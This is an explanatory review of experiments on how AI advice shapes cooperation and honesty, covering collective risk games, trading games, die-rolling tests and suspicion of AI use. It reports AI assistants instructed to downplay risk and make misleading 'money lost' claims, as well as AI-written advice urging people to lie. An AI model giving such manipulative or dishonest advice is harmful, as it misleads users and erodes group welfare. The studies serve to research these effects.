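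About a third of dictators give nothing, so for them the "selfish" advice to give $2 is advice to be more generous. If some of them follow it while other dictators cut their gifts from $5 to $2, the average gift could barely change even though the advice changed many choices. The full distribution of gifts, particularly the share of people who give exactly $2, will be more informative than the average.

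DePaemelere and colleagues also plan to have 950 other people rate how socially appropriate each division is, depending on what advice the dictator received. These ratings could help explain any effect on giving. If raters find an $8 to $2 split more acceptable after an AI has recommended it, the advice provides a moral excuse that other people recognise. If the ratings stay the same but dictators keep more, the advice must work in some other way, perhaps by easing the dictator's guilt or suggesting what other dictators do. A further 120 people will predict the most common choice after selfish AI advice, to test whether outsiders can foresee how people respond to it.

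## Repeated group games with an AI assistant

In a repeated game, advice can affect more than the person who hears it, because everyone sees how the group did and adjusts. An effect that looks small in a single choice may grow or disappear over several rounds.

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) studied 1,283 people in 307 games of five rounds each. Some groups had an AI assistant that urged members to contribute more, and others had one that urged them to contribute less.

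### The collective risk game

In the collective risk game, a group must put enough tokens into a common pool to prevent a disaster, in this case a fictional flood. Groups have up to five members, who each get 10 new tokens per round and decide how many to contribute. The target is 6 tokens per member, or 30 for a full group. If the group reaches it, everyone keeps the tokens they did not contribute. If the group falls short, there is an 80% chance that all members lose their remaining tokens for that round. Players learn the group's total after each round, but not how much each member gave.

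If the other four members give 24 tokens between them, a player who gives 6 keeps 4 for certain, while a player who gives nothing has a 20% chance of keeping 10, an expected 2. Contributing is better even for someone who cares only about money. The same holds whenever a player can bring the total to 30 by giving fewer than 8 tokens. If the others reach 30 on their own, or give less than 22, a player who cares only about money gives nothing.

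The game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, contributions add up to exactly 30, nobody gives more than 8, and members keep an average of 4 tokens each. In the other, nobody gives anything and each member expects 2 tokens. The game fails Dawes's strict definition of a social dilemma because free-riding does not always pay more. It is closer to the threshold games in which Croson and Marks tested suggested contributions.

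Advice to give less therefore doesn't always benefit the player who follows it. Take a player who plans to give 6 tokens and considers giving 4. If the others give 26 or more, giving 4 saves the player 2 tokens. If they give 24 or 25, giving 4 makes the group miss its target, and the player gives up a certain 4 tokens for a 20% chance of 6, an average loss of 2.8. A player who is sure that the others will give at least 24 gains on average from giving 4 only if the chance that they will give 26 or more is above 58%. Advice to give more doesn't always help either, since tokens above the target benefit nobody.

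### Results with cooperative and selfish assistants

Møller and colleagues randomly assigned whole groups to a condition, so all members had the same kind of assistant. Control players made a single choice within 30 seconds. The other players first made a pledge and could revise it after reading a short message or chatting with the assistant for at least 30 seconds. The messages all recommended high contributions. The selfish assistant had instructions to play down the risk of disaster and to present giving less as smart and rational. In two of the four AI conditions, the assistant also personalised its arguments to the player.

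| Condition | Average contribution | Targets met out of 5 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Short message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

Each token a player kept was worth 5 cents. Players would have earned $1.00 each if everyone in their group had given exactly 6 tokens in every round, and could have expected $0.50 if nobody had ever given anything. Players with the personalised selfish assistant gave away more than half of their tokens and earned $0.49, about as much as if nobody had contributed.

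Players with the selfish assistant earned bonuses 28% lower than those in the control groups, so "selfish" describes only the behavior the assistant promoted. Everyone in the group received similar advice, so no one could take advantage of unadvised partners. One player with a selfish assistant might do better among four players without one, but the experiment did not include such groups.

The control players had no chance to reconsider, which could account for some of the differences. This is probably a minor problem, because players who read the short message did have that chance and contributed almost the same amount as the control players. It also doesn't affect the comparison between the two personalised assistants, whose users followed the same steps and whose contributions differed by 1.16 tokens.

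### Whether selfish advice was more persuasive

Møller and colleagues conclude that the selfish assistants had larger effects than the cooperative ones. Compared with the control groups, the cooperative assistants raised contributions by about 0.3 tokens, and the selfish ones lowered them by 0.7 to 0.9. But the cooperative assistants typically suggested giving only 1 token more, while the selfish ones suggested giving 2 to 3 tokens less.

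A rough calculation can allow for this. If the typical selfish suggestion was a cut of 2.5 tokens, the change per suggested token was:

| Assistant | Change from control | Typical suggestion | Change per suggested token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | +0.32 | +1 | 0.32 |
| Cooperative, personalised | +0.27 | +1 | 0.27 |
| Selfish | −0.68 | −2.5 | 0.27 |
| Selfish, personalised | −0.89 | −2.5 | 0.36 |

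The result is around 0.3 in both directions. These figures are not true weights of advice, because they compare different groups of players and average over five rounds in which players also reacted to each other. They also depend on the assumption that people move in proportion to the change the assistant suggests. If a request for 1 token less would have moved people as far as a request for 2.5 less, the selfish assistant was more persuasive. An experiment with suggestions of equal size would settle this.

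Relative to the room for change, cooperative and selfish advice had about equally strong effects on how often groups met the target. Control groups met it in 75% of rounds, so an assistant could raise the success rate by at most 25 percentage points but could lower it by up to 75. This makes the asymmetry seem much stronger in the raw number of targets met. The cooperative assistants prevented 43% of the failures that would otherwise have occurred, or 36% when personalised. The selfish assistants eliminated 32% of the successes, or 46% when personalised.

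Groups in other experiments have succeeded less often. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) cites success rates of 50% to 60% for human groups in high-risk games of this type. Cooperative advice might have a larger effect in groups that fail more often without it.

### Why the selfish effect lasted

The cooperative assistants' effect was clearest in the first round and then faded, while the selfish assistants' effect remained statistically significant throughout. Part of this difference could come from the selfish assistants' effect being larger. If both effects had halved after the first round, the larger one could still have been detectable when the smaller one no longer was.

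The share of players who wrote at least one message did not fall significantly over the five rounds, and the number of messages stayed roughly the same, so players don't seem to have simply lost interest in the assistants.

The rules of the game are a better explanation. Once a group has passed its target, members can see that they gave more than they needed to. One player, who had given 8 when the group reached 31, told the assistant that giving 7 might still bring the total to 30. That is correct, but if two players each give one less, the total drops to 29 and the group misses its target. Seeing the total therefore gives players a reason not to follow advice to give more.

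A group that has fallen well short can struggle to recover. If everyone in a full group gives 5.4 tokens, the total is 27. To close the gap alone, one player would have to give 8.4 tokens and keep only 1.6, less than the 2 they could expect from giving nothing. The group can recover if several members raise their contributions together, but they cannot talk to arrange this. Selfish advice in the first round could therefore lower contributions for the rest of the game, even if nobody listened to the assistant again.

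Habits may add to this. Møller and colleagues cite a long-running experiment by Szekely and colleagues (2021) in which norms became firmer over repeated rounds, and players then responded less to changes in risk. If a norm of giving little forms early, it may be hard to change.

Another possibility is that players welcomed an excuse to keep more. They pushed back more when the assistant suggested raising a contribution. When it suggested a cut, they tended to reply with strategic reasoning about how low they could go. People might respond this way to a convenient excuse, but so would a sensible player in a group that usually met its target. Giving the advice only in the first round would help separate these explanations. If the selfish groups kept failing without further advice, players' reactions to each other would be enough to explain why the effect lasted.

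The later rounds also provide weaker statistical evidence than the first. Møller and colleagues tested individual contributions, which are independent of each other only until players see their group's first result. It is more cautious to treat each game as one observation. If the results of any two rounds in the same game have a correlation of 0.5, the groups with the personalised selfish assistant met fewer targets than the control groups by almost five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. The groups with the non-personalised cooperative assistant met more targets than the control groups by just under two standard errors. The evidence that selfish advice did harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that cooperative advice helped over the whole game.

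### Tailoring the advice to the player

The personalised assistants adapted their arguments to the player's social value orientation, a measured preference for how to divide resources between oneself and others. Before the game, players answered nine hypothetical questions about sharing money with a stranger. One question offered these options:

| Option | For the player | For the stranger | Orientation |
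|---|---|---|---|
| A | $480 | $80 | Competitive |
| B | $540 | $280 | Individualistic |
| C | $480 | $480 | Cooperative |

Option A gives the player the largest lead, option B the most money, and option C an equal share. Møller and colleagues assigned a type to anyone who chose consistently in at least six of the nine questions, and nobody qualified as competitive.

When the assistant promoted contributions, it appealed to cooperative players' sense of duty and told individualistic players that contributing was insurance against losing their own money. When it promoted selfishness, it was instructed to tell cooperative players that others would exploit them and individualistic players that every contributed token was "money lost". The "money lost" claim is misleading, since a player whose tokens bring the group up to its target usually earns more by contributing. The selfish assistant therefore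 often had the weaker argument in this game, whereas in Aharon and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the chatbot that promoted cooperation had to make the false claim about earnings.

The warning about exploitation affects conditional cooperators differently because it leads them to expect others to give less. In these groups, the other members were also hearing reasons to give less, so the assistant could cause the lower giving it predicted.

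Personalising the cooperative assistant had no clear benefit, and the non-personalised version did slightly better over the whole game. Personalising the selfish assistant lowered the number of targets met by a further 0.5 per game. Under the same assumption about correlated rounds, this difference is only 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

The effect of the advice depended on the player's type. Cooperative players' contributions differed from the control level only with the selfish assistants, while individualistic players gave significantly more with the personalised cooperative assistant. In both cases, the advice changed the behaviour of people who were inclined to do something else. This may be because cooperative players had little room to give more and individualistic players had little room to give less.

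Longer chats were associated with larger changes, particularly in the first round. People who are already wavering may have more to discuss, so this doesn't prove that longer chats are more persuasive.

### Assistants that failed to raise cooperation

Other researchers have had less success using AI to raise cooperation. Møller and colleagues list five studies that found little or no benefit. Two papers state their conclusions in their titles: *Norms in Conflict: Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination* (Qiao, Tabarrok and colleagues, 2026) and *Assistant Robots with an Agenda foster Uncooperative Behaviors* (Brito and colleagues, 2025). Renoux and colleagues (2025) studied feedback from an artificial agent in *The Effect of Agent-Based Feedback on Prosociality in Social Dilemmas*.

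The other two studies are Anwar and Georgalos's repeated games against a chatbot and the experiment on unequal AI help by Shen, Karpus, Kosch and colleagues (2025). Neither included an adviser that urged everyone in a group to cooperate, so they provide little evidence about whether such an adviser would work.

Møller and colleagues suggest that earlier assistants failed because they supplied information or encouraged strategic thinking without trying to persuade anyone. This is plausible for games with simple rules, because players mostly lack knowledge of what the others will do, and an assistant that talks to one player at a time may not have it either. The one-shot donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, which also found no effect, fits this explanation. Their chatbot had no instruction to favour either side, and it affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with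 47% for human advisers.

The title of *Norms in Conflict* points to another difficulty, which is that group members may disagree about what is fair. In an invented example, an AI recommends that flatmates pay for a washing machine according to how much each will use it, but some of them think equal shares are fair. The advice then adds to the disagreement it was supposed to resolve. More persuasive wording would help only if it got everyone to accept the same rule.

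The null results may also reflect small samples. Over five rounds, the cooperative assistants in the collective risk game raised contributions by only about 5%. Even with around 50 games per condition, the evidence that groups met the target more often was not entirely conclusive. An experiment with 20 groups per condition would probably miss an effect of this size, so a null result would be compatible with the modest benefit that Møller and colleagues report.

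### When people change or ignore good advice

A player who ignored the assistant in the collective risk game may have been right to do so. In the trading game in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the AI's proposals were usually better than people's own. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as 7 red chips for 3 green ones, and the other two could accept or decline. Players kept any gain over the starting value of their chips. Both sides must agree to a trade, so nobody has to make a sacrifice for the group, and the game is not a social dilemma.

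The 243 participants each played three games, each with a different form of AI help, in random order. An Advisor recommended a move that the player could accept, change or ignore. A Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. A Delegate chose and made the move, and the player could not veto it. On every turn, players decided whether to use the help.

When asked which they would choose for another game, 44% of participants picked the Advisor, 19% the Delegate, 15% the Coach and 21% no AI. One participant liked the Advisor because "I still have full control".

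Human groups in an earlier study achieved 53.7% of the largest possible total gain. Access to the Delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. Only the Delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it lost significance when Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10). The earlier groups had the same pay, recruitment criteria and interface, but participants were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. The evidence for an advantage of delegating is therefore only suggestive.

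Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a "human filter". With the Advisor and the Coach, people changed or ignored good proposals and returned to cautious, equal trades such as one chip for one chip. The Delegate's proposals reached the other players unchanged.

Their data fit this account only partly. The table gives the average joint gain from each accepted trade:

| Form of help | Trades proposed with AI | Trades proposed without AI |
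|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 3.29 | 3.11 |

Accepted trades that began with the Advisor were almost as good as those from the Delegate, and almost as numerous (158 compared with 160). The clearest difference was in the trades people proposed by themselves, which were better in the Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a spillover, in which the Delegate's good trades improve the offers available to everyone. But players chose when to use the AI. If they handed their hardest turns to the Delegate and kept the easy ones, their own trades would look better even without a spillover.

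Time pressure may also have led some people to ignore good advice. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the AI took about 10 seconds to respond. With the Advisor, they still had to read the recommendation and decide what to do.

Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by Domingos and colleagues (2021) in which people playing a collective risk game cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents. But whether a group benefits from letting an AI decide, instead of letting people choose whether to follow its advice, depends on what the AI recommends. In the trading game, people lost money because they preferred even swaps, but in a group with a selfish assistant, people who ignored advice they thought unfair would have helped everyone reach the target.

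### Driving assistance and taking turns

An assistant can also change how people treat each other without recommending anything. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 120 pairs of people drive cars towards each other on a single-lane road. Each driver wanted to reach the other end as quickly as possible. Swerving off the road avoided a crash but cut the car's speed by 75%. Some pairs steered remote-controlled robot cars and others steered virtual cars. Some could send messages, and some had autosteering, which moved the car aside before a collision.

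This is a version of chicken. Suppose a driver who swerves gets 6 points, and a driver who goes straight gets 10 if the other swerves. If both go straight, they crash and get nothing. Two drivers who take turns swerving average 8 points each, compared with 6 if they both swerve every time. But to start taking turns, one driver has to give way first, with no guarantee that the other will do so next time.

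Autosteering reduced collisions but made drivers less likely to take turns. Without it, pairs with real cars used messages to coordinate and reciprocated more than pairs with virtual cars. This advantage shrank with autosteering. Shirado and colleagues conclude that autosteering reduced people's need to coordinate and turned their attention to their own interests.

The change may not require any shift in attitude. If both drivers go straight and the system steers both cars off the road, each gets about 6 points instead of nothing. Going straight then earns 10 if the other driver yields and about 6 if not, while swerving earns 6 either way. A driver therefore loses nothing by refusing to yield, although taking turns would still earn both drivers more. If the system only recommended swerving, drivers would still risk a crash and so would still have a reason to cooperate.

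## Experiments on dishonest advice and moral excuses

In the collective risk game, a player who took advice to give less could end up with less money. Other experiments avoid that complication by having people roll a die in private and report the result for pay. A higher report always earns more, nobody can check it, and no other participant loses anything, so people who report honestly do so mostly because of the rule against lying. A moral excuse is a reason or source of permission that lets someone act selfishly with less guilt or blame. If self-serving advice works as a moral excuse, it should do so in this task.

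Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) used this task in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* to compare advice to lie with advice to be honest. The task is not a social dilemma, since lying takes money only from the researchers' budget. But the paper cites evidence that people who lie in the task are also more likely to dodge fares on public transport and to miss work without a reason.

### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

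Participants could earn 50 pence for each point they reported from a die roll, from £0.50 for a 1 to £3 for a 6. The researchers paid one participant in ten, so adding a point to a report was worth 5 pence on average. Truthful reports would average 3.5.

Leib and colleagues asked 367 people to write at least 50 words of advice for a future participant. Some advisers could earn £3 if their reader reported honestly, and others if their reader reported a 6. Readers did not know about these bonuses. The researchers then trained a language model separately on the honest and the dishonest texts and had it write new advice of each kind. They had planned to use GPT-2 but switched to GPT-J, a larger model with openly available code. GPT-J is still an early model, with 6 billion parameters, and participants read a short text from it instead of chatting with it.

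Two coders rejected texts that were incoherent or unclear, or that recommended the wrong thing, and the researchers drew 20 of each kind from those that passed. This made the human and AI advice comparable in quality, but participants saw only AI advice that people had approved.

In the main experiment, 1,817 other people read one of these texts, or none, before reporting their roll. About half of those who received advice knew whether a person or an AI had written it. The rest knew only that either was equally likely. People without advice reported 3.98 on average, so some of them lied. The other groups reported these averages:

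| Advice | Source hidden | Source known |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| Honest, from the AI | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Dishonest, from the AI | 4.59 | 4.61 |

Dishonest advice raised the average reported roll by about 0.6, worth 30 pence to a participant whose roll counted. Honest advice made no detectable difference. Neither who wrote the advice nor whether participants knew the source mattered. When the source was hidden, participants guessed it correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance.

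Paying advisers only when their reader reported a 6 might have made their texts unusually pushy, so Leib and colleagues recruited another 207 advisers, who earned whatever their reader earned. Most of them encouraged lying without being told to. The researchers used 20 of their texts, 16 of which recommended lying. A model trained on their advice recommended lying in 11 of 20 texts. Readers of these texts reported averages between 4.25 and 4.57 across groups. Sharing the user's financial interest may therefore be enough for an adviser to increase dishonesty.

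Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the size and statistical significance of the main results. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but the reanalysis did not test whether new participants would respond the same way, or how they would respond to a current model.

### How much room honest advice had

Honest advice could lower the average report by at most 0.48, from 3.98 to 3.5, while dishonest advice could raise it by 2.02, to 6. The difference in their effects is therefore weak evidence that people accept advice to lie but ignore advice to be honest.

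Dishonest advice moved the average 30% of the way to its limit. Honest advice that moved it the same share of the way to the opposite limit would have lowered it by only about 0.15. Across all four groups that read honest advice, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of roughly 0.24 to a rise of 0.21. The results are therefore consistent both with honest advice being just as persuasive and with it having no effect.

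In an earlier experiment by the same team, reported in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), 1,572 people rolled a die and reported the result to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the two reports matched, each player earned 50 cents per point. Otherwise, neither earned anything. A high report therefore also gave the partner a chance to earn more, which may have made lying feel generous.

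The AI advice in that experiment came from GPT-2. When participants did not know the source, their average report was 4.22 without advice, 4.22 after honest AI advice and 4.99 after dishonest AI advice. Dishonest advice moved the average 43% of the way to 6. Equally effective honest advice would have lowered it by 0.31, which by a rough calculation is at the very edge of the 95% confidence interval. Together, the two experiments suggest that advice to lie has more effect than advice to be honest, but the evidence is weaker than the contrast between 0.6 and zero implies.

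Some of the advice to be honest was also poor. One AI text in the later experiment said that honesty would give the reader "a chance of getting the highest number possible", although lying is a more reliable way to get it. Another claimed that cheating would only hurt the reader. Advice to be honest written by people was no more effective. Most participants presumably already knew they were supposed to tell the truth, so a reminder may have had little effect, whereas a suggestion to lie was new.

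### Following a costly rule from a chatbot

People can be quite willing to lose money to follow an unfamiliar instruction. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and nobody benefited when a participant obeyed it.

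The researchers told half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half that another participant had. Both statements had some basis, because GPT-5 mini agreed to impose the rule in 45 of 100 separate chats, and 28% of people in an earlier survey had also agreed to impose it.

Compliance was 64.3% for the rule set by ChatGPT and 63.9% for the rule set by a person. Suri and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points, and they regard any smaller difference as too small to matter. They had expected people to obey the human more often. Participants did feel closer to another participant than to ChatGPT (average ratings of 5.7 and 3.9 on an 11-point scale), but this did not produce a difference in compliance.

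Every participant saw a rule, so neither 64.3% nor 63.9% measures the effect of advice. That effect was probably large, though, because participants would have had no obvious reason to wait without a rule. This suggests that people do not simply reject instructions that go against their interests. Honest advice in the die-rolling experiments may have failed because many participants were already honest, whereas few would have done what the rule about the coins required without being told.

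However, an instruction labelled "the rule" is more forceful than advice, and it appeared in the researchers' instructions regardless of who had supposedly chosen it. In earlier experiments of this kind, between half and two thirds of people followed the rule, which the experimenter had usually set. If participants were obeying the researchers, changing the name attached to the rule would make little difference. Obedience to the researchers would also explain why people complied even though their average trust in the rule setter was slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Bénabou and colleagues' account of bare commands does not easily explain this compliance.

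### Inconsistent moral advice

Researchers can use moral dilemmas to test whether people follow advice when neither answer earns them money. ChatGPT's early answers were useful in such tests because they were inconsistent. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* that the advice influenced people's moral judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Participants also underestimated its influence on them.

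One of the dilemmas was whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that would otherwise kill five people. According to Leib and colleagues' summary of the research on sacrificing one person to save five, most participants agreed with the advice, whether it was for or against the sacrifice. A reader who sees only one answer cannot tell that ChatGPT gave someone else the opposite one. In their later experiment, Krügel and colleagues reused answers from December 2022 because newer versions of ChatGPT recognised the dilemma and recommended neither option.

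These results show that advice can change moral judgments without offering an excuse for selfishness. People also underestimated the advice's influence, which fits poorly with the excuse explanation, because someone who believes they would have reached the same answer anyway can't easily blame the chatbot for it. However, participants may have denied the influence to seem independent.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports two follow-up studies with a total of 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but it did not affect some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who worried more about making mistakes were more open to both kinds of advice, while trust in AI did not predict how much ChatGPT's advice influenced them. This fits the idea that people follow advice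 because they fear being wrong on their own. Advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect, so permission to give in to temptation does not always change people's choices. But impatience is rarely a moral failing, and people may not need an excuse for it.

### Testing the excuse explanation

If dishonest advice works as permission, it should mainly affect people who already want to lie. No experiment covered here measured whether participants wanted to lie before they received the advice. The die rolls were also private, so the researchers could not tell which participants had lied.

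When the source was hidden, 21% of people reported a 6 without advice, 32% after dishonest AI advice and 39% after dishonest human advice, compared with 17% if everyone had been truthful. If everyone who rolled a 6 reported it, about 5% of the people who rolled another number claimed a 6 without advice, and 19% did so after dishonest AI advice. The AI advice therefore persuaded roughly one in seven of them to tell the most profitable lie, while four in five still didn't tell it. Those who changed may have been waiting for an excuse, or the advice may have given them the idea. In the collective risk game, the selfish assistants reduced contributions even among players with a cooperative orientation, which suggests that selfish advice also affects people who are not openly selfish.

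The excuse explanation also predicts that advice from a poor source will still work as an excuse. The evidence supports this. Participants who knew that an AI had written their advice read that it worked by predicting the next word, much like predictive text on a phone. They lied just as much as those who thought their advice came from another person. That person was also a poor source, a stranger who had never played the game. But an argument can change someone's mind on its merits, so indifference to the source does not prove that people wanted an excuse.

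The results gave less support to the prediction about responsibility. Leib and colleagues asked participants to divide responsibility for their report on a scale from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). Participants who knew the source of the advice accepted most of the responsibility but assigned some to the adviser, with an average of 28 for an AI adviser and 27 for a human one.

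If people use advice as an excuse, they should shift more responsibility to the adviser after dishonest advice than after honest advice. When the AI source was hidden, the average responsibility shifted was 26 after dishonest advice and 24 after honest advice, a difference that could easily be chance. People who received no advice did not answer this question because they had no adviser to share responsibility with, so it is unknown whether advice reduced people's sense of responsibility overall.

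Guilt is even harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 8.2 without advice and 11.1 after dishonest advice, although this increase was not quite statistically significant. Reports exceeded the honest average by more than twice as much after dishonest advice as without advice, so dishonest advice might have reduced the guilt attached to each lie. But guilt averaged only 4.1 after honest advice, even though those participants inflated their reports by about as much as participants without advice. Because the guilt measure halved with little change in lying, it is a poor guide to how guilty people felt about lying.

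The private die roll also doesn't test excuses made to other people. Those may be more effective, since Leib and colleagues found in their carbon-offset experiment that observers punished selfish choices less when the person choosing had received selfish advice.

### Other explanations for the effect of dishonest advice

Dishonest advice also changed what people thought about lying. After reporting their roll, participants rated how justifiable, appropriate and common it was to report a higher number than the real one. When the source was hidden, their average ratings out of 100 were:

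| Reporting a higher number is... | No advice | Honest AI advice | Dishonest AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifiable | 29 | 29 | 41 |
| Appropriate | 25 | 22 | 34 |
| Common | 66 | 63 | 75 |

The excuse explanation predicts the rise in the first row. The rise in the last row supports a different account, in which people take advice to lie as a sign that others are lying. Many people adjust to what others do. In the coin experiment, 44% said they would follow ChatGPT's rule if no more than a fifth of participants followed it, compared with 66% if more than four fifths did. Suri and colleagues paid some participants according to these answers, which gave participants a reason to answer truthfully.

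When Leib and colleagues accounted for all three ratings and for shared responsibility, the gap in reports between dishonest and honest AI advice shrank from 0.59 to 0.40. Participants who thought lying was more justifiable or more common tended to give higher reports. These beliefs explain at most about a third of the effect. They may explain less, because participants gave the ratings after reporting, and someone who has just lied has a reason to call lying common and justifiable. Asking for the ratings before the roll would avoid this, though it might make people think harder about honesty.

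Participants may also do what they think the researchers want, which is known as experimenter demand. Someone who reads advice to report a 6 on a university's study page may take it as a hint that the researchers don't mind lying. Who gave the advice would then hardly matter, which is what Leib and colleagues found. Honest advice should carry a similar hint, but there is so little room for improvement that its effect would be hard to see. The researchers could weaken the hint by telling participants that a computer had picked the text at random from a pool containing both kinds of advice.

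Delegation experiments provide better evidence that people look for excuses. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises experiments in which 95% of people reported truthfully when no machine was involved. About 75% did so when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, and only around half when they chose the data to train it. When they only set a goal, more than 84% were dishonest. Vaguer instructions made it easier to profit from a lie without asking for one. Advice does not provide this excuse, because people who follow it still have to report the false number themselves. That may be one reason most participants in the die-rolling experiment did not claim a 6 they hadn't rolled.

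The closest test with a recent chatbot is Maier and colleagues' donation experiment. They expected that ChatGPT-5.5 could easily supply justifications for keeping the money, such as a convenient definition of fairness. Participants also saw advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, so an agreeable chatbot could be well placed to provide excuses. ChatGPT-5.5 had no significant effect on donations, but a Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence for no effect (2.4 to 1).

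This is weak evidence against the excuse explanation. When the chatbot suggested a specific donation, it was larger on average than what people gave, so few participants can have received a clear recommendation to keep everything. A stronger test would assign selfish and generous advice at random, as DePaemelere and colleagues planned, but first ask everyone what they would like to do and what they think they ought to do. If selfish advice works by giving people permission, it should have the largest effect on those whose two answers differ.

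## How others treat people who may be using AI advice

People in a social dilemma react to each other, and they may do so before anyone has received advice. For example, a flatmate who suspects that the others will ask a chatbot how to get out of cleaning has a reason to clean less now. Nobody else could react in the die-rolling experiments, because participants reported their rolls in private.

### When other group members might use AI

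Atella-Suri and Kube tested this in April 2026 with 241 people from the University of Bonn's volunteer pool. Groups of four played the public goods game once and then the weakest-link game once. In one condition, nobody was allowed to use AI, and everyone knew it. In another, participants were not allowed to use AI but read that some of the others might be using it. A third set of participants were allowed to use AI and read that some of the others might be deciding without it.

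| Average, from 0 to 20 | Nobody may use AI | Only others may use AI | Participant may use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game (tokens)** | | | |
| Contributed | 9.53 | 7.39 | 7.06 |
| Expected others to contribute | 7.79 | 7.28 | 6.39 |
| Considered the acceptable minimum | 7.26 | 6.47 | 6.06 |
| Thought others considered the acceptable minimum | 8.64 | 6.61 | 6.54 |
| **Weakest-link game (hours)** | | | |
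| Put in | 12.62 | 10.40 | 10.84 |
| Expected others to put in | 11.38 | 9.41 | 9.30 |
| Considered the acceptable minimum | 10.98 | 8.85 | 8.70 |
| Thought others considered the acceptable minimum | 10.05 | 9.03 | 8.46 |

Learning that others might use AI lowered contributions by 22% and effort by 18% among people who could not use it themselves. Atella-Suri and Kube give about 29% and 21% because they divide each difference by the lower figure. They had predicted the fall in contributions but expected effort to rise, because an AI could point out that everyone does best when all four put in 20 hours.

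Neither estimate is precise. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about zero to 4.4 in both games. The test of contributions was also one-sided, meaning it tested only for a fall. The result would probably not have been significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

The people who were allowed to use AI behaved much like those who only suspected others of using it, so access to AI seems to have added little to the effect of suspicion. But these figures do not measure the effect of AI advice, because the experiment did not record who consulted an AI or what it recommended.

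### How suspicion can lower cooperation

Cooperation among conditional cooperators can collapse because they suspect each other of following AI advice, even if nobody has used a chatbot. Suppose four players each match what they expect the other three to give on average, and each has been planning to give 9 tokens. Now each suspects that one of the others will follow a chatbot's advice to give nothing. The expected average falls to (9 + 9 + 0) ÷ 3 = 6, so each player gives 6. A player who realises that the others are making the same calculation expects (6 + 6 + 0) ÷ 3 = 4, and one more step lowers the expected average to below 3.

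The participants in Bonn did not go nearly that far, and their answers only partly fit this account. Atella-Suri and Kube asked them how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Conditional cooperators made up 73% of those in groups without AI and 80% of those who suspected AI use, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who would never contribute was 12% in the first group and 13% in the second, so suspicion did not turn cooperators into free-riders.

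Players' estimates of others' contributions fell by only half a token in the public goods game, too little to explain the 2.1-token drop in their own contributions. The wording of the question may have hidden part of the change, because it was about what most participants in the study had contributed, not what the player's own group would do. A player could distrust the three possible AI users in their group and still have the same view of participants in general.

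Some people may also have become less willing to reciprocate. Conditional cooperators in groups without AI gave about 0.94 tokens more for each extra token the others gave on average, while those who suspected AI use gave 0.80 more. Pessimism can't explain this difference, because the question specified how much the others would give. However, the difference was not reliable when Atella-Suri and Kube included everyone, so the evidence is only tentative.

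In the public goods game, people who suspected AI use thought that others would accept a contribution 2 tokens lower. This relaxed norm was the clearest change in their beliefs. They also gave less, but the relaxed norm does not explain the drop in any simple way, because among people whose other beliefs were the same, those who thought others demanded more contributed less.

Participants also felt less close to people who might use AI. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated their closeness to other group members at 6.2 when nobody could use AI, and their closeness to members who could use it at about 5. Participants who had AI access themselves also rated their closeness to others with access at about 5. This suggests that the distance comes from something about AI use, and not just from one person having access when the other doesn't.

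Even so, closeness explains little of the drop in contributions. After Atella-Suri and Kube accounted for beliefs, closeness and general trust, people who suspected AI use still gave 2.2 tokens less. The same adjustment shrank the drop in effort in the weakest-link game from 2.2 hours to about 0.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Lower expectations may therefore be enough to explain the drop in effort, but most of the drop in contributions remains unexplained. But participants stated their beliefs only after choosing, as in Aharon and colleagues' experiment, so those beliefs are weaker evidence.

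It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI. People who learn that a restriction applies to them but not to everyone may resent it, whatever the restriction is. A comparison group told that some members could phone a friend would help separate resentment from distrust of AI.

### Whether the suspicion is justified

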